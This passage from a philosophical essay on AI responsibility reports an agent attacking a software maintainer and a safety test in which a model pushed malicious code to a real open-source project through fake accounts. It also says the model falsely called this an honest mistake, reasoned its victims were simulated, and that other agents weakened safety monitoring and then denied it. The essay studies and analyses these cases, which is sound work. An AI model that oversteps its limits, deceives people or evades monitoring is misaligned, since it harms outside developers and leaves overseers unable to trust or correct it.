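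Fenoglio says that in exchanges with language models, people do all the scorekeeping. They decide whether an output is correct and bear the consequences of acting on it, and an output that no one takes up has no standing. A more capable model would make this easier to forget but wouldn't change it. He accepts Lindsey's finding that models have limited, unreliable introspection, but replies that an accurate report on one's inner workings is still not a commitment. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a position in the practice.

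This fits part of what happened to Rathbun. Its apology meant something to the other people in the discussion only because they chose to read it as an apology. Shambaugh wrote his reply to the agent mostly to show future agents that might come across the page how to behave, which is closer to putting up a sign than to having a conversation. When he wanted to know why the attack had happened, he appealed to the operator.

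But communities can be wrong about who is able to answer. Courts in the American South refused to let enslaved people testify against white people, although enslaved people were as able as anyone to say what they had seen and why they had acted. Fenoglio could reply that enslaved people held one another to account, so they did belong to a practice, though not the court's. That reply is fair, but we still want to say that the court was mistaken about what these people could do. A community can also make the opposite mistake. If a village agreed to hold its church clock answerable for being late, the clock would still be unable to answer.

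Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, also starts from practice but reaches a different result. She argues that the ways we hold people responsible reflect and encourage a fairly modest kind of agency, and that some robots are capable of it. A robot that reliably followed moral rules could then be responsible enough to belong to the moral community. Rathbun wouldn't have qualified, because its article attacking the maintainer broke such rules. Still, her argument suggests that judging responsibility by our practices won't necessarily exclude machines.

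Matplotlib's rule is a small example of how people in a practice decide whom to admit. It required a human who could show that they understood the code, so that the maintainers had somebody to question. The maintainers wanted to teach people who would remember the lesson and might still be around next year, and Shambaugh turned the agent away partly because he expected it to do neither. If an agent could be corrected in February and still act on the correction in June, whichever model it was running on, the maintainers would need a different reason to keep excluding it.

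## A UK test in which a model did what it called harmful

The public record was too limited to show why Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh. Five months later, another AI agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a different software project. Researchers had a full record of this agent's work, so they could go back to a point in it, change what the agent had been told and see what it did next.

The agent was Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the UK's AISI was testing for its ability to break into computer systems.

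### What Mythos 5 did

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which each model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI gave the models internet access to download tools. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

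In the worst run, Mythos 5 decided it could get into the network through a piece of open-source software that was in fact unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. A member of the public examined the code safely and warned the maintainers. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 passed off the problems as an "honest mistake" while trying to put the malicious code back. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it as telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

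The maintainers never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it said that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that vigilant people had stopped them.

Mythos 5 said there had been an honest mistake, which is one of Strawson's excuses, and that the warning was unfair, which is a moral complaint. It used both concepts correctly, but both claims were false. The attack failed technically, since it would not have led to the data even if the maintainers had accepted the code. It also wronged the maintainers by trying to trick them.

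AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs its instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, and nobody had told the models to leave people on the internet alone. But Mythos 5 also took unauthorised action in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. In any case, being unable to complete a test doesn't excuse interfering with people outside it.

### Replaying the attack

In its notes, Mythos 5 called the people it was dealing with "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, it would have had an excuse, because nobody can wrong a character in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much the belief mattered.

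An agent on a long job regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The AISI team took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications. Some were evidence, such as the fact that one developer's account was much older than the exercise. Others were direct statements that the developers were not authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. From each version of the summary, the team either let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the internet, or asked it questions about the maintainer. They ran 25 continuations from each of nine versions, ranging from no clarifications to all 16.

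With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The team counted preparing a further attack as continuing. Mythos 5 largely stopped only when the team added a section telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked when they had said this would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never did. But the result depends partly on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and conduct in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

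The edited summary also still listed the attack among the next steps, so Mythos 5 was reading both a warning that real people would get hurt and a plan, apparently its own, to go ahead. A new employee who inherited notes like these might assume that somebody had already weighed the warning. She should still ask, but going ahead would reveal less about her than if she had thought of the plan herself.

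Anthropic ran its own replays and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the main numbers. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points in the run, but in 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. When replays started from the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of them, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the attack had acquired a kind of "momentum".

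The thought of harm to real people strongly affected what Mythos 5 did before the attack began, but hardly at all afterwards.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divide reasons-responsiveness into receptivity and reactivity. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise the reasons there are, and reactivity is the capacity to turn those reasons into choices and actions.

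Fischer and Ravizza set a much higher standard for recognising reasons (receptivity) than for acting on them (reactivity). A responsible agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, so someone who thinks £1,000 is too much for a ticket should think the same of £2,000. Some of those reasons must be moral, which is why Fischer and Ravizza do not hold certain psychopaths responsible. Reactivity requires only that, in some possible situation, the agent would have a sufficient reason to act differently and would do so for that reason. A shoplifter who would leave a necklace alone if a guard were watching is able to leave it alone, so they would not excuse her for failing to leave it alone out of respect for its owner.

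The questions in AISI's replays come close to measuring receptivity. Mythos 5 did fairly well on them, since it gave the right answer more often as the evidence mounted. It did worse when the team told it to investigate whether the maintainer was real. It concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real. But the investigation took place in a simulation, so it is hard to say what a sensible investigator should have concluded.

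Letting Mythos 5 continue the task measures reactivity. Facts about harm didn't stop it, but an order not to attack usually did, so it was able to stop. That may be enough for Fischer and Ravizza, but critics think their standard is too lenient. Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man so afraid of leaving his house that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, though he would run outside if the house caught fire. It seems wrong to say he could have gone to the wedding just because a fire would have got him out.

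An order is also a different sort of reason from somebody's safety. A soldier who spares prisoners only when his officer tells him to is responding to the order, not to the prisoners' safety. Anthropic's early replays are better evidence that Mythos 5 could act on a moral reason, because the edit in those replays mentioned harm to people. But Anthropic had to put that thought into the model's reasoning, so the replays show what Mythos 5 does once it has the thought and are weaker evidence of whether it would have had the thought unaided.

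The two measurements are also hard to combine because Fischer and Ravizza ask about the process that actually led to the act, not about everything the person can do. A woman who tramples her neighbour's flowers while sleepwalking isn't to blame, however sensibly she reasons when awake. So it matters whether the same process answered AISI's questions and ran the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the training details needed to check this. If they are right, its good answers are poor evidence of what it could recognise while attacking. Across the models tested, the model considered harm to real people in its written reasoning in between 11% and 57% of the runs in which it attacked.

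### Weakness, indifference or disconnection

People also do things they call wrong. A man may know he ought to phone his lonely father but watch television instead. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and he is still answerable for it, because he sees the reason to phone and could act on it. A psychopath may tell you that hurting people is wrong without treating that as a reason to stop, which is why Shoemaker does not count him as answerable.

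A third possibility is that the model's moral statements and its choices have little to do with each other. A bank's compliance staff might tell callers that an investment is unsuitable for pensioners while its sales staff, who never speak to them, sell it to pensioners. The sales staff wouldn't be struggling against temptation. Experiments on models' explanations suggest that something similar could happen in language models, since Claude 3.5 Haiku described one method of adding numbers and used another.

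Weakness of will fits Mythos 5 badly. The man in front of the television thinks about his father at least now and then, whereas models often attacked without any recorded thought of harm. If the problem were psychopathy, the thought of harm would make no difference when it did occur, but in Anthropic's early replays it made a very large difference.

Mythos 5 also tried to explain the harm away. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was a bot, though a human's project can have one too. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never send it to attack a stranger, which assumes that the exercise had sent it to do so. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment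 was fake, but it really was 2026.

None of the bad arguments the team found supported the view that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as an attack went on. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. The team had another model review what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 of these runs. The reviewing model judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and in favour in only one. The team calls the pattern "motivated reasoning".

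A person can't use ignorance as an excuse if it came from motivated reasoning. If a hunter who badly wants a deer hears something move behind a hedge, tells himself that nobody ever walks there and shoots a rambler, he can't defend himself by saying he didn't know it was a person. His self-deception also suggests that he isn't a psychopath, since someone who didn't care about ramblers wouldn't need to persuade himself that there weren't any.

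Drawing the same conclusion about Mythos 5 would be risky. The AISI team hypothesizes that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. A model trained that way could write that its victims were simulated without having any qualms to overcome. The third possibility therefore seems most likely for an attack already under way, but the early replays show that the disconnection was incomplete.

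It also matters who can bring conduct into line with stated judgments. The bank is answerable for its sales because its directors can make the sales staff follow the compliance office's guidance. Mythos 5 evidently had no such way to make its conduct match its answers, though Anthropic may have had one.

### Shallow alignment and the newer models

The philosopher Raphaël Millière had already described a weakness of this kind in a 2025 paper, "Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment". Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. Millière argues that the training gives models shallow habits of response but not the ability to notice such conflicts and reason through them. He was concerned about users who exploit the conflicts, for example by presenting a dangerous request as a plea for help. People can fall for similar tricks, but he thinks their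 ability to deliberate gives them some protection.

No user was trying to trick Mythos 5. A difficult task was enough to make finishing the job conflict with leaving strangers alone, so his charge may apply more widely than he claimed. But models do sometimes deliberate. In one run, Opus 5 wrote that it should weigh the risk to real people, investigated further and convinced itself that the maintainer was simulated. In another, it called such an attack "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". Models seem to have some capacity to deliberate, but it is unreliable.

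The AISI team built 100 new simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
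| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but Opus 5.5 deserves more credit for its record, because a model that stops only when it is blocked has not shown restraint. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

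Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, whereas AISI can't rule out that the models behaved better because they suspected a test. Peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 gives some reason to take AISI's worry seriously. A model that holds back because someone may be watching is responding to a reason, but that reason is the risk of being caught rather than the harm it would do.

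GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. If it believed this, its attacks don't show indifference to anyone, but they still broke the limits of the exercise.

### Dishonesty and failure

Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", and Constantin quotes the company as calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

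The second phrase is a technical evaluation and, unlike a judgment of dishonesty, it depends on what the model's makers wanted. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. By that standard, if swindlers built a model to cheat pensioners and it insisted on telling the pensioners the truth, that would also be an alignment failure.

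The word fits Mythos 5 better than it fitted Cicero, which considered messages only in terms of the moves they might lead to. Using a second account to vouch for the first helps only if readers think it belongs to a different person, so Mythos 5's plan depended on giving the maintainers a false belief.

But describing dishonest conduct accurately is not the same as morally criticizing whoever engaged in it. Anthropic does seem at one point to consider mitigating circumstances. It judged that Mythos 5 had overstepped its task somewhat less badly than in a similar incident, because it had tried the permitted methods first and the faulty instructions made success by those methods "very difficult, if not impossible". A court might weigh such circumstances when judging a defendant, but an engineer investigating failed brakes would also record that the road was icy, so noting them need not be a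 moral judgment.

Anthropic's response to the incident is more telling. Its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely. At the end of August, the company discussed this and other incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and in October it published the replays. A hospital that found a surgeon had lied to her patients would ask for her side of the story and expect her to face them. Anthropic instead examined Mythos 5 to find out what made it lie, as one would examine a defect. It used a moral word because the defect was in how the model treated people.

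That is fine as long as people don't use the word to shift blame from the company to the model. The maintainers can reasonably ask Anthropic why it trained a model that behaved this way, and AISI why it let the model act on the internet.

OpenAI disclosed a case involving two of its agents three days before the two reports on Mythos 5. ABC News reported that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI used a milder word, saying this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

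Over-persistence might explain why an agent weakened the monitoring, but it doesn't obviously explain why it would deny doing so afterwards. In a person, the denial would suggest that she knew she had done something people would object to. An agent's denial might have the same explanation, in which case it would be a lie. It would not be a lie if the agent no longer had a record of what it had done, or if it issued the denial only because denials usually follow accusations in the text it learned from. If OpenAI can't tell which explanation is right, asking the agent again won't settle it, because the agent's word is already in doubt.

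### Persuasion or repair

Persuading someone means giving her a reason and leaving her to decide whether to act on it, while repairing something means changing it so that it works as its owner wants. The replays from the middle of the attack make persuasion look hopeless, because Mythos 5 already had excellent reasons to stop and could state them when asked.

Training can blur the distinction. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. The models also improved when trained on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on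 that test but not their results in separate audits.

This is encouraging because AISI found a gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did, and here practice in giving good advice improved the models' conduct. The models also seem more like a pupil who understands a method than one who has memorised last year's answers. Still, the researchers changed the models through training, which gave them no chance to consider the reasons and reject them. Parents also teach a toddler to share without asking his permission, but they hope he will one day be able to tell them when they are wrong. A model would need a similar ability to have a normative commitment.

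Developers also cannot count on such training to carry over to new situations. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A fictional dilemma is also very different from a hacking exercise in which every permitted approach has failed.

Another replay could test how far persuasion can go. In the main replays, Järviniemi and colleagues either asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer or let it continue the task, so it did not resume the task after giving its answer. They could ask first, wait for it to write that the attack would harm a real person, and then tell it to carry on with the exercise. If it dropped the attack because of what it had just written, arguing with it would have some point, at least until the session ended.
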